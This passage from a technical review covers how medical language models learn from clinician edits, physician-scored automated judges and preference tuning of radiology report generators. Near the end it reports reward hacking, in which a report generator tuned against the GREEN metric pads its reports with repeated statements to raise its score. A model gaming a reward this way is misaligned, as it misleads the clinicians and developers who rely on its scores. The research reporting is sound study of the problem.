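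On average, the edits changed only about 6% of the text, but some mattered a great deal. In two published examples, the model wrote just "chest pain". The edited versions read "Confirms chest pain" for one patient and "Denies chest pain" for the other.

The dashboard did not log keystrokes, so SALT has to work out what changed. It lines up the draft and the edited version with an algorithm that biologists devised for comparing proteins, then sorts the tokens into three groups: kept, removed and added. Training makes kept and added tokens more likely and removed tokens less likely. With $U$ for the stretch of conversation, $y'$ for the draft and $y$ for the edited version, the loss is

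$$\mathcal{L}_{SALT} = -\sum_{kept,\,added} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, U) \;-\; \sum_{kept} \log p_\theta(y'_t \mid y'_{<t}, U) \;-\; w \sum_{removed} \log\big(1 - p_\theta(y'_t \mid y'_{<t}, U)\big)$$

The first sum is the ordinary SFT loss on the edited text. The second reinforces the parts of the draft that the clinician left alone. The third is the "unlikelihood" term, which costs more the more confident the model was in a word that the clinician took out, and $w$ sets its weight. (The formula in the paper penalises added words as well. That contradicts the paper's stated aim, which the version above follows.)

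For example, a clinician might change "Small right apical pneumothorax" to "Small left apical pneumothorax". Suppose that after "Small", the model gives "right" a probability of 0.7 and "left" 0.2 (invented numbers). The added word, "left", adds $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$ to the loss, as it would in SFT. With $w = 1$, the removed word, "right", adds another $-\ln(1 - 0.7) = 1.20$, which falls to 0.11 if training lowers the probability of "right" to 0.1. SFT alone lowers that probability only indirectly, by raising the probability of "left".

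SALT's measured benefit over SFT was small. Yao and colleagues scored new summaries against held-out edited ones with ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. SFT on the edited text scored 57.8 and SALT scored 58.4. The F1 for medical concepts rose from 61.0 to 62.1, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap on both measures. Words of the kind clinicians had deleted appeared about 5% less often after SALT than after SFT, but deleted medical concepts appeared only 1% less often, so the penalty seems to have affected wording more than medical content.

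Fine-tuning on a few edits also made the model worse at its original task. On the older conversations, ROUGE-1 fell from 36.1 to 34.3 after SFT on the edits, and to 34.8 after SALT. Yao and colleagues restored it to 36.3 by mixing in one old training example for every two edits and treating its human-written summary as an edit of the model's draft, which they call an "imitation edit". Imitation edits do not closely resemble real edits, since the human summaries differed from the drafts in 46% of their tokens before filtering.

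*SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024) points out that DPO, an alternative that would train the model to prefer the edited text to the draft, may suit small edits badly because it rewards and penalises many of the same tokens. Words before the first change cancel out of the DPO loss because both texts contain them in the same context. Shared words after it are rewarded in the edited text and penalised in the draft. In the example, DPO rewards "apical pneumothorax" after "Small left" and penalises it after "Small right", though the radiologist did not object to those words.

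Yao and colleagues compared SALT and DPO on GPT-2, a small general model. SALT reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.394, and the better of two DPO settings reached 0.379. However, the two DPO models ranked the edited summary above the draft in only 48% and 53% of test pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. They had evidently learned very little, and better tuning might have closed the gap.

SALT identifies which words a clinician changed, but not why. It would penalise "pneumothorax" when a clinician shortens it to "PTX", just as it would penalise "right" when a clinician corrects it to "left", and it would reward "smaller than yesterday" if a clinician added it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a user was fixing an error or following a personal preference. The method also treats every kept word as approved, although clinicians can anchor on a draft and leave its mistakes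 in place.

### How many edits a model can learn from

In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) tried to separate useful edits from the rest. Like the SALT team, they worked with Abridge, a company whose software drafts clinical notes. They began with 30,000 real visits from 2023 to 2026, covering more than 50 specialties, and studied how clinicians had edited the diagnosis and plan section of each note.

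They estimate that over 45% of these notes contain at least one ungrounded edit, meaning a change in clinical content that the model's input does not support. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers checked 20 of the flagged notes and agreed with 16 (80%), which gives $0.57 \times 0.80 = 0.456$. Because the sample was so small, the 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from 56% to 94%, which puts the estimate between 32% and 54%. The calculation also leaves out ungrounded edits in notes that the model did not flag.

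An ungrounded edit may be accurate, and may even be the most useful sentence in the note, because the clinician might have examined the patient, phoned a relative or seen a late blood result. As a training target, however, it causes the same problem as "smaller than yesterday".

### Simulated edits to hospital summaries

The real edits are confidential, so Jeong and colleagues built a dataset for other researchers to use. Its edits are simulated, and no clinician corrected any of the drafts. The dataset is based on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, and covers the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts the main events, diagnoses and treatments of a stay. The input is every earlier note in the patient's record, including nursing charts and chest X-ray reports.

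The drafts came from three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Jeong and colleagues started with 5,821 admissions and dropped those whose notes were too long for a given model, which left 3,302 to 4,775 training examples per model.

GPT-5.5, a general model from OpenAI, then played the part of the clinician, using the summary that a real clinician had written for the same admission. It worked in two steps:

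1. It changed the draft's clinical content to match the real summary. It corrected conflicting facts, added missing ones, cut redundant details, replaced vague terms with specific ones (such as "antibiotics" with "vancomycin") and adjusted how certain the statements sounded.
2. It changed the style to match, including the abbreviations, the use of bullet points and the order of the patient's problems.

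Three members of a panel of nurse practitioners with hospital experience judged each of 25 sampled edits. By majority vote, all 25 were changes that a practitioner might reasonably make. Of these, 21 also agreed with the real summary, and the other four did not alter the clinical content.

Plausible edits can still be unusually heavy. GPT-5.5 was told to keep each text close to the draft's length, but the average rose from 107 words to 305 for Qwen and from 192 to 369 for Gemma. Real users of the SALT system changed about 6% of the text. Their summaries were much shorter, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a busy doctor is unlikely to triple the length of every draft. The simulated edits are probably more like a clinician's rewrites than corrections.

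### Extracting the actionable edits

To sort the edits, Jeong and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the draft, the edited version and all the patient's earlier notes. The model split the changes into "atomic edits", each the smallest change with a single intention. It then classified each edit by whether it changed clinical content, whether the notes supported it if so, and whether most clinicians would make it or it was a personal preference.

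A filter then undoes the unwanted edits by deleting what they added, restoring what they removed and reversing any substitutions, and the model trains on the resulting text. The "grounded" filter undoes only clinical edits that the notes don't support. The stricter "grounded and global" filter also undoes personal edits. For the sentence about the pneumothorax, both filters would keep the corrected side and the rib fracture and delete "smaller than yesterday". The stricter one would probably also restore "pneumothorax" in place of "PTX".

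The tagger made a fair number of mistakes. It agreed with clinicians about whether the notes supported a change for 75% to 80% of edits, and about whether the change was clinical for 18 of 24. On whether the change was a personal preference, it agreed in only 13 of 25 cases, close to what guessing would achieve. The nurse practitioners were unanimous on that question for just 16 of the 25.

### What raw and filtered edits did to the models

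Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned each of the three models on edited versions of its own drafts, using SFT on a small set of added parameters. The table gives the results for two of them. Term overlap measures how closely the medical terms in a summary match those in the real clinician's summary. Supported statements is the average share of a summary's claims that the patient's notes support. The accuracy score runs from 1 to 5 and also measures faithfulness to the notes. Software computed all three measures.

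| Model and training data | Term overlap | Supported statements | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no fine-tuning | 0.230 | 86.4% | 2.32 |
| Gemma, raw edits | 0.359 | 79.9% | 2.14 |
| Gemma, grounded edits | 0.355 | 87.6% | 3.16 |
| Qwen, no fine-tuning | 0.253 | 90.0% | 3.39 |
| Qwen, raw edits | 0.380 | 75.3% | 1.94 |
| Qwen, grounded edits | 0.371 | 88.0% | 3.32 |

Training on raw edits made the summaries look much more like a clinician's, but it also raised the share of unsupported statements in Qwen's summaries from 10% to about 25%. With the grounded filter, both models kept nearly all of the gain in term overlap, while Qwen's grounding fell only slightly and Gemma's improved. Raw edits also raised Llama's term overlap, from 0.290 to 0.363, but cut its accuracy score from 2.92 to 1.95. The grounded filter again improved its summaries with little or no loss of grounding.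 The filtered models achieved these results even though their summaries were longer (220 words on average for Qwen, up from 109), which gave them more chances to make errors.

A further experiment with Qwen supports the explanation that ungrounded edits caused the damage. Jeong and colleagues undid a random 0%, 30%, 50%, 75% or 100% of these edits, and the accuracy score rose each time, from 1.94 to 2.21, 2.40, 2.72 and 3.32. Term overlap hardly changed, which is not very surprising because they had already removed unsupported details from the reference summaries, so learning to write such details would do little to raise a model's overlap score.

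Clinicians' comparisons gave similar results, though on a very small sample. For 10 admissions, nurse practitioners judged whether the original model's summary or a fine-tuned model's summary was better grounded in the notes. The model trained on raw edits did worse than the original in eight cases. With the grounded filter, the fine-tuned model did better in three cases, equally well in six and worse in one. With the stricter filter, which also removes "personal" edits, it did better in five, equally well in one and worse in four. Removing personal edits therefore has no clear benefit for grounding, and it tended to reduce agreement with the clinicians' summaries. Because the tagger identifies personal edits at about chance level, the stricter filter must also discard some useful corrections.

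GPT-5.5 wrote, tagged and undid the edits, so its own additions may have been unusually easy for it to recognise. Jeong and colleagues repeated the tagging and filtering with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and filtering still helped, but less. Qwen's share of supported statements was 83.5% with Claude, compared with 88.0% with GPT-5.5 and 90.0% before any fine-tuning. Real edits might be even harder for either model to sort.

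Fine-tuning on the clinicians' original summaries, with no drafts or edits involved, also reduced grounding for all three models on every measure. The problem therefore isn't specific to edits. Old radiology reports likewise teach models to invent comparisons with earlier images. Filtering can prevent that, but a model can learn to make real comparisons only if developers supply the earlier image.

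### EyeFM's feedback loop and its trial

Neither the SALT experiments nor *Actionable Feedback* tested whether a model that had learned from edits helped anyone treat patients. But the developers of EyeFM, a vision-language model for eye care, tested it in a randomised trial, which they published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They trained the model on 14.5 million eye images of five types and on clinical text such as examination notes.

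EyeFM also has a feedback feature. *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology* (Ashraf, Adams and colleagues, 2026), a commentary on the trial, says that clinicians give feedback or corrections during assessment, and that these "can be used to refine the system's performance". The news outlet CGTN (2025) calls it a "quick loop" that makes the model suitable for both poorly equipped clinics and specialist hospitals. Neither account explains how a correction reaches the model, how many clinicians contributed, or whether the corrections changed the model's weights, its prompts or something else. Without those details, we can't tell whether the loop is closer to SALT, RLHF or an ordinary error log.

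The trial took place at one screening centre in China, with 668 participants at high risk of retinal disease. Of the sixteen ophthalmologists, eight were randomly assigned to work with EyeFM and eight to provide standard care. An expert panel determined the correct diagnoses. Ashraf and colleagues report most of the results, and Trinoskey reports the referral figures in *Clinical trial shows "eye care copilot" can improve retinal disease diagnoses*.

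| Outcome | With EyeFM | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 92.2% | 75.4% |
| Correct referral decision | 92% | 80% |
| Patients who followed self-management advice | 70.1% | 49.1% |
| Patients who followed referral advice | 33.7% | 20.2% |
| Standardisation score of the written report | 37 | 33 |

These differences are large, and they are far more informative than a comparison of word overlap because they concern what doctors decided and what patients then did. But each group had only eight ophthalmologists, so a few especially good or poor ones could shift the result more than would be expected in a trial of 668 patients. The trial also followed patients only briefly and did not measure whether anyone's sight improved as a result.

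None of this reveals what the feedback loop contributed, because the two groups differed in everything EyeFM offers: the 14.5 million images, the drafted text, a second opinion on every patient, and whatever the model had gained from clinicians' corrections. Let $c_0$ be the rate of correct diagnosis under standard care, $c_1$ the rate with a version of EyeFM that had never received feedback, and $c_2$ the rate with the version in the trial. Then

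$$c_2 - c_0 = (c_2 - c_1) + (c_1 - c_0) = 16.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

The trial measured only the total, and nobody measured $c_1$. Feedback might therefore account for ten of those points or none, and it might even have made the model slightly worse.

To measure the effect of feedback, the developers could add a third group of ophthalmologists who use the same model without it. If the effect is modest, the trial would need to be much larger. Detecting a rise from 90.2% to 92.2% with the usual 80% power would take about 3,100 patients in each of the two EyeFM groups, even before allowing for differences between doctors. A cheaper first step would be to run both versions of the model on the same stored images and compare their diagnoses. Jeong and colleagues used this design, with one starting model and several sets of edits, so they can attribute a change in the summaries to the edits.

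## Automated judges built from a sample of physician scores

Developers can compare two versions of EyeFM on stored images because a panel can settle each diagnosis in advance. Written reports have no such predetermined answers, so every draft has to be read. Jeong and colleagues used software for most of that work.

To build an automated judge, physicians score a sample of texts and developers fit a program to those scores. The program then scores the remaining texts, so physicians have fewer to read. The reward model in RLHF works in much the same way, but a judge usually takes more than the draft as input, such as the radiologist's own report or a list of criteria. Researchers mostly use judges to evaluate finished models. Judges can also supply the reward in training, with the usual risk of reward hacking.

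### RadCliQ: predicting radiologists' error counts

Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, took 50 chest X-ray studies from MIMIC-CXR and set four candidate reports beside each original. Six board-certified radiologists, all co-investigators on the project, then counted the errors in the 200 candidates under six headings:

- a finding that the original report does not contain
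- a missing finding
- a finding in the wrong place
- a finding of the wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier examination that the original does not make
- a missing comparison that described a change

They counted clinically significant and insignificant errors separately, so each radiologist produced 12 numbers per candidate, and the six together produced 14,400.

RadCliQ, the judge that came out of this work, does not look for errors itself. It combines the scores of simpler metrics to predict how many errors the radiologists would count. The first version used BLEU and RadGraph F1, which measures how far two reports overlap in the findings, body parts and relations that a program extracts from them. A linear regression on the radiologists' counts gave

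$$\text{predicted errors} = 1.642 - 0.559\,b - 0.526\,g$$

where $b$ and $g$ are the candidate's BLEU and RadGraph F1 scores, in standard deviations above the average. An average candidate gets 1.6 errors, and one that is a standard deviation better on both metrics gets 0.56. A candidate more than about 1.5 standard deviations better on both gets a negative number of errors, so the formula is more useful for ranking reports than for counting mistakes.

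The regression explained 42% of the variation in the counts on the same 200 candidates the developers had used to fit it. Kendall's tau measures how well it ranked them, as the share of pairs that two scorers put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. RadCliQ reached 0.52, compared with 0.50 for BERTScore, the best single metric. Later versions combined more metrics, and *FineRadScore* (2024) describes a test on 40 held-out candidates.

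The radiologists' counts also have weaknesses as a target. The radiologists compared each candidate with the original report, not with the X-ray, so the counts treat the original's omissions as correct. Yu and colleagues retrieved the candidates from real reports on other patients, choosing ones that scored well on one of four metrics. These reports contain few of the stranger mistakes a model might make. *RadRef* (2026) therefore adds 500 studies with drafts from two report generators to its tests.

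A raw error count also favours short reports. According to *RaTEScore* (2024), candidates of fewer than 10 words commonly had no errors, while those of more than 25 words averaged over three. *ReEvalMed* (2025) objects that the radiologists never recorded why they considered an error significant. A judge trained on the counts can learn which mistakes mattered, but the reasons are missing from its training data.

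### GREEN: counting errors with a language model

GREEN does look for errors. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters to compare a draft with the radiologist's report, list the errors under the same six headings, and count the findings on which the two reports match. The score is

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

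or zero if nothing matches. Insignificant errors have no effect.

GPT-4, rather than radiologists, labelled the training data, 100,000 pairs of reports from six public collections. A report generator wrote a fifth of the candidate reports. The rest were reports on other patients, or originals that the developers had changed by deleting sentences or altering findings. Radiologists contributed the six headings and the ReXVal counts, which Ostmeier and colleagues used for testing. GREEN is therefore trained to apply the radiologists' scheme as GPT-4 does, and it is small enough for a hospital to run itself.

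One of the published training examples shows the arithmetic. The original report describes faint infiltrates (hazy patches) in the "upper middle right field", a doubtful patch behind the heart that suggests infection, clear spaces at the base of the lungs, and nothing else of note. The candidate moves the infiltrates to the "upper dorsal right field". GPT-4 counted one significant error, in the location, and three matched findings:

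$$\frac{3}{3+1} = 0.75$$

The candidate also changed the "faint" infiltrates to "subpleural" ones, which GPT-4 did not flag. Counting that change as a second significant error would make the score $3/5 = 0.60$. One of the three matches was the stock phrase "No other notable findings", and without it the original score would be $2/3 = 0.67$.

The formula gives every finding the same weight. If a radiologist reports the small pneumothorax and four normal findings, a draft that repeats the normal findings but omits the pneumothorax has a GREEN score of $4/5 = 0.80$. A draft that includes the pneumothorax but makes a significant error on one of the other findings also scores 0.80, even if only the first draft would lead a physician to send the patient home.

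The GREEN score correlated with the radiologists' total error counts at a Kendall's tau of 0.63, compared with 0.61 for a later version of RadCliQ, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The sum of the errors that GREEN found correlated much better, at 0.79. Ostmeier and colleagues put the agreement between experts at 0.81 in one place and between 0.48 and 0.64 in another. The GREEN score is as good as a radiologist by the lower range but clearly worse by the 0.81 figure. Two radiologists' counts of significant errors differed by 0.83 per report on average, and GREEN's differed from theirs by 1.02.

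In a harder test, two other radiologists looked at 100 chest X-rays, each with two machine-written reports, and each picked the report they preferred. Ostmeier and colleagues dropped the cases on which the radiologists disagreed. GREEN picked the same report as the radiologists in 62% of the remaining cases (95% interval 49% to 75%), so it may have done no better than chance. The width of that interval suggests that only about half of the 100 cases were left. If so, the radiologists agreed with each other about as often as they would have by guessing, perhaps because both reports were often poor.

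### PrecepTron: fine-tuning on a few scored cases

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (September 2026), Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues tested how few physician scores an automated judge needs. They gathered 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to texts by 160 clinicians and nine AI models in seven earlier studies. All the tasks involve clinical reasoning in text, and none involves reports on images.

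Their judge, PrecepTron, starts from Qwen3-32B, an open language model. For each scoring scheme, the team trained a small set of added parameters to reproduce the physicians' scores, using 2 to 46 cases per task. They counted two scores as agreeing if they differed by no more than one point on a 0-to-5 scale (for the first and last tasks below) or, for the other tasks, by no more than 10% of the maximum score.

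| What the physicians scored | Physicians with each other | Qwen3-32B, untuned | PrecepTron | Best of three large commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible diagnoses for difficult published cases | 92% | 82% | 92% | 87% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, on a 19-point scheme | 67% | 46% | 61% | 68% |
| Decisions about treatment and tests | 95% | 72% | 80% | 84% |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 76% | 81% | 82% |
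| Diagnoses for real emergency patients | 88% | 87% | 91% | 91% |

Buckley and colleagues conclude that light fine-tuning was the only strategy that "consistently reached physician-level agreement", though in their results it did so on three of the five tasks. No single commercial model reached that level on as many tasks, since the best results in the last column come from different models on different tasks. On the 19-point scheme, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the physicians 68% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-5 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.6.

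Prompting worked less well. Adding five scored examples to Qwen3-32B's prompt cut agreement on the consultation notes from 76% to 67%, and an automatic prompt optimiser cut agreement on treatment decisions from 72% to 63%. The commercial models received only the published scoring schemes and might have done better with examples.

### Quadratic-weighted kappa

Percentage agreement can overstate a judge's accuracy when most scores are high. Suppose physicians give ten answers eight 5s, one 4 and one 2. A judge that gives every answer a 5 is within one point of the physicians on nine of the ten, or 90%, even though it doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

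Quadratic-weighted kappa corrects for this. For scores $a_i$ and $b_i$ on the same $n$ answers, it is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j (a_i - b_j)^2}$$

The numerator is the average squared gap between the two scores for an answer. The denominator is the average squared gap when the scores are paired at random. Squaring makes a three-point disagreement count nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the judge that always awards 5, both averages are 1.0, so kappa is 0. A judge that gave the weakest answer a 3 and matched the physicians on the rest would have a numerator of 0.1, a denominator of 1.26 and a kappa of 0.92.

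| Task | Kappa between physicians | Kappa for PrecepTron |
|---|---|---|
| Published cases | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Treatment and tests | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Consultation notes | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Emergency patients | 0.66 | 0.60 |

By this measure, PrecepTron reached the physicians' level on only one task. On the emergency cases, fine-tuning lowered kappa from 0.68 to 0.60, even though percentage agreement rose. The physicians' 67% on diagnostic reasoning also looks much better by this measure, because they largely agreed on which answers were better even though they rarely chose the same score on a 19-point scale.

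The comparison with physicians also slightly favors the judge. When several physicians had rated an answer, the researchers compared PrecepTron with their reconciled or average score, but compared the physicians with one another. An average is less affected by any one person's inconsistency, so it is easier to match.

Even so, 93 scored answers to just two cases raised agreement on diagnostic reasoning by 15 percentage points, an impressive gain from so little data. The scores had to cover the whole range, however. When the team stopped repeating the rarer scores during training, kappa on the consultation notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51 because the judge drifted towards the most common scores, though percentage agreement changed little.

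A judge trained this way also learns the panel's scoring habits. GPT-5 received only the first 20 tokens of a case about a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart, and suggested an overactive thyroid and two abnormal heart rhythms. The real diagnosis was an abnormal passage between her oesophagus and the sac around her heart. PrecepTron gave the answer 5 out of 5, the score for including the correct diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues suggest that PrecepTron may have picked up the physicians' leniency.

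### Rubrics that physicians write and a model applies

With a rubric, physicians write criteria before anyone sees the answers, and a language model then checks each answer against them. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the total positive points available.

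Suppose a patient writes that they are suddenly short of breath. A rubric might give 7 points for advising emergency care and 3 for asking about chest pain, and deduct 8 for suggesting that the patient wait a few days. An answer that only advises emergency care scores $7/10 = 0.70$. One that asks about chest pain and then suggests waiting scores $(3-8)/10 = -0.50$. Unlike GREEN, a rubric can therefore penalize one omission much more heavily than another, but someone has to decide the weights for every case.

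GPT-4.1 applies the criteria, and physicians made 60,896 judgements of their own to check it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports the results. Agreement between the model and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement between physicians. The model's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.709. The judgements cover only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, so they are weak evidence of how well GPT-4.1 applies the thousands of criteria each written for a single case.

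Newer benchmarks differ in size and scoring. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional has 525 cases in which clinicians consult a model, and that it adjusts scores for length. *ClinConsensus* (2026) covers 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 criteria each, uses two automated graders, and gives no credit to an answer that meets too few criteria. Not all rubrics come from physicians. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), published in November, uses its author's own drafts, which physicians have not finished reviewing.

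Developers also use rubrics to train models. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025) describes Shanzhi-M1, a medical model trained with a rubric-based reward model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how models exploit such rewards, including on HealthBench.

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the physicians' role more fully. The team began with 7,034 medical questions, each with two answers that ordinary users had already compared. Three physicians then made their own choice between the answers. GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric to explain the majority's choice, one physician proposed corrections, and a second had to approve the result. About three quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round.

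Training on these examples raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench's hardest 1,000 questions from 5.2% to 22.9%. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 33.4% after the team condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles and used those principles to generate criteria for more questions. In an earlier trial, SFT on answers written to satisfy HealthBench's rubrics had raised scores on the training questions but brought no lasting improvement on new ones. The gains are large, but HealthBench also scores answers against written criteria, so they are weaker evidence that patients would get better advice.

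### What disagreement does to the target

Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases in HealthBench's check. They answered "met" 77% of the time overall, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would have disagreed on 35% of cases. Corrected for chance, their agreement is a little under 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between strict and lenient physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians barely changed the disagreement rate, so replacing graders would do very little to reduce disagreement. Another 15.8% of the variation came from the choice of criterion. The remaining 81.8% includes both real differences in the quality of answers and disagreements about the same answer.

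When a conversation lacked information that someone could have supplied, the odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Genuine medical uncertainty had no such effect. More complete cases might therefore reduce disagreement, although missing context explained only about 3% of it.

Disagreement between physicians also limits how well any judge can appear to perform. Suppose every criterion has a right answer, and each physician independently finds it with probability $p$. Two physicians agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Setting this to 77.5%, the share of HealthBench cases without a split, gives $p \approx 0.87$. A perfect judge would agree with a single physician only 87% of the time, and a judge that agreed more often would have to match some of that physician's mistakes. The majority vote of three physicians would be right about 95% of the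 time, so a perfect judge would agree with it more often.

The calculation fails when physicians make the same mistake. If three radiologists check the draft "No pneumothorax or effusion" against the X-ray and only one notices a small pneumothorax, a majority vote records the draft as correct. An average records a third of an error, the same as if one reader had objected only to the wording. A judge trained on either number will learn to score such drafts as correct or nearly correct, and will repeat that mistake across thousands of reports.

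Lyu and colleagues' physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of the 7,034 questions, so the majority vote overruled at least one physician on about 3,150. Many of those dissenters were presumably wrong, but the labels don't show which. Buckley and colleagues used a reconciled score where the physicians had recorded one, which at least gives a dissenter the chance to persuade the others. Borgohain and Mariathas cite work that would keep the disagreement and have the judge model it, so a developer could send disputed cases to a specialist or check them against a later scan.

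### Experts and costs compared with general RLHF

The physician panels vary enormously in size, and some are larger than the group of contractors behind InstructGPT.

| Project | People | What they judged or wrote |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors | Rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts |
| RadCliQ | 6 radiologists | Error counts for 200 reports, each counted by all six |
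| PrecepTron | 11 physicians | 9,217 scores from earlier studies |
| ClinAlign | 111 physicians | Choices and rubric corrections for 7,034 questions |
| HealthBench | 262 physicians | 48,562 criteria, plus 60,896 judgements as a check |

Medical expertise does not make labellers agree much more often. The 55.2% unanimity in ClinAlign means that two physicians made the same choice about 70% of the time, slightly less often than InstructGPT's labellers did. But physicians matched the original users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time, which Lyu and colleagues take as a systematic difference between clinical and lay preferences. If they are right, a medical model trained on general preference data would learn preferences that differ from physicians', although physicians agreed with users only six to ten percentage points less often than with each other.

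The physicians' work on ClinAlign took 632.2 hours and cost $15,172.80 at $24 an hour, or about $2.16 per question, which is cheap for expert judgement. At an assumed $200 an hour for a US specialist, it would cost about $126,000, still a small sum for a company developing a medical model.

The hours are harder to explain than the price, because they come to only 5.4 minutes per question. In that time, three physicians had to compare two answers, and the rubric had to be corrected in a fourth review and approved in a fifth. A quarter of the questions also went through further rounds. Each step therefore took about a minute on average, which may be enough to choose between two short answers about a cold but is very little time to find what a rubric has left out.

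## Preference tuning of report generators without clinicians

Developers can also use a judge's scores to rank drafts, and DPO needs only ranked drafts. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose leaving radiologists out of this step because their feedback would cost too much at scale. Software can instead compare the drafts with the report a radiologist has already written for each X-ray in a collection such as MIMIC-CXR.

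The argument that radiologists' feedback costs too much is sound at this scale. Hein and colleagues tuned one of their models on 80,000 X-rays. At five minutes per X-ray, ranking drafts for all of them would take a radiologist about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. The old reports also make judging easier, because a judge only has to compare a draft with the existing report. Otherwise it would have to interpret the X-ray, which is the task the report generator is still learning.

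### How CheXalign makes its pairs

The procedure has four steps:

1. The report generator writes four reports for each training X-ray, with enough randomness that they usually differ.
2. A judge scores each one against the radiologist's report. Hein and colleagues tried two judges separately: GREEN, which counts matched findings and significant errors, and BERTScore, which measures general similarity in meaning.
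3. The highest-scoring report becomes the preferred one in a pair and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. If all four scores are equal, the X-ray is dropped.
4. DPO, or a variant of it, trains the report generator on the pairs.

Suppose the radiologist's report for the patient with the small pneumothorax reads "Small right apical pneumothorax. No effusion. Normal heart size." Four invented drafts might score as follows with GREEN:

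| Draft | Matched findings | Significant errors | GREEN | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Right apical pneumothorax. No effusion. Normal heart size." | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | Preferred |
| "Small right apical pneumothorax. Small left effusion. Normal heart size." | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | None |
| "No pneumothorax. No effusion. Normal heart size." | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | None |
| "No pneumothorax. Small left effusion. Normal heart size." | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | Rejected |

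The resulting pair is sensible. But because GREEN weights every finding equally, it can't separate the two middle drafts, and the method uses neither.

Hein and colleagues applied the method to two open models, CheXagent (8 billion parameters) and CheXagent-2 (3 billion). CheXagent-2 also receives the reason for the examination, and it had about 148,000 training X-rays, nearly twice as many as CheXagent. For CheXagent, GREEN produced 78,754 pairs, in which the preferred reports scored 0.63 on average and the rejected ones 0.26.

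They also compared DPO with four variants using CheXagent. Length-controlled DPO adds a term for the difference in length between the two reports. Identity preference optimization (IPO) sets a fixed target for the gap between the reports' log-ratios, so widening the gap beyond that target does not lower the loss. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a good or bad label for each report, not a pair. Odds-ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a penalty for the rejected report to the SFT loss and needs no frozen copy of the starting model.

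### What the tuning gained

For CheXagent, the table shows the best variant for each judge, and for CheXagent-2 it shows DPO. The last column is the average of four CheXbert F1 scores, out of 100.

| Model | Judge and method | GREEN | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | No tuning | 0.249 | 47.9 |
| CheXagent | GREEN, KTO | 0.328 | 51.7 |
| CheXagent | BERTScore, KTO | 0.304 | 54.6 |
| CheXagent-2 | No tuning | 0.326 | 55.1 |
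| CheXagent-2 | GREEN, DPO | 0.387 | 56.4 |
| CheXagent-2 | BERTScore, DPO | 0.352 | 55.0 |

Tuning on GREEN naturally raises GREEN scores, so CheXbert F1 is the fairer test. CheXagent improved clearly on it, and CheXagent-2 hardly at all. Using BERTScore as the judge worked better for CheXagent, even though BERTScore has no radiology-specific component. Hein and colleagues suggest that the model had over-optimised GREEN. Average accuracy on six other image tasks barely changed, so the tuning doesn't seem to have harmed the models' performance on other tasks. All of these results come from single training runs.

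Scores for some conditions fell, which the averages don't show. F1 for fractures was lower in all 12 tuned models than in the model each started from, though in one case only by 0.001. For CheXagent-2, it fell from 0.330 to 0.255 after tuning on GREEN and to 0.271 after tuning on BERTScore. Tuning CheXagent-2 on BERTScore also cut its F1 for pneumonia from 0.284 to 0.066. Hein and colleagues give no confidence intervals for single conditions, and fractures are rare, so some of these drops may be noise. But one would expect F1 for fractures to fall after training on old reports that seldom mention them.

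### Longer reports for a higher GREEN score

When Hein and colleagues chose their training settings by GREEN score, DPO lengthened CheXagent's average report from 55.8 words to 140.2, compared with 58.4 for the radiologists' reports. Most of the added text repeated or reworded earlier statements in the same report. IPO also lengthened reports, to an average of 100.2 words, while KTO and ORPO had much less effect on length.

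This is reward hacking, and GREEN's formula helps to explain it. If a draft has $m$ matched findings and $e$ significant errors, adding $a$ more matches and $b$ more errors raises the score whenever

$$\frac{a}{a+b} > \frac{m}{m+e}$$

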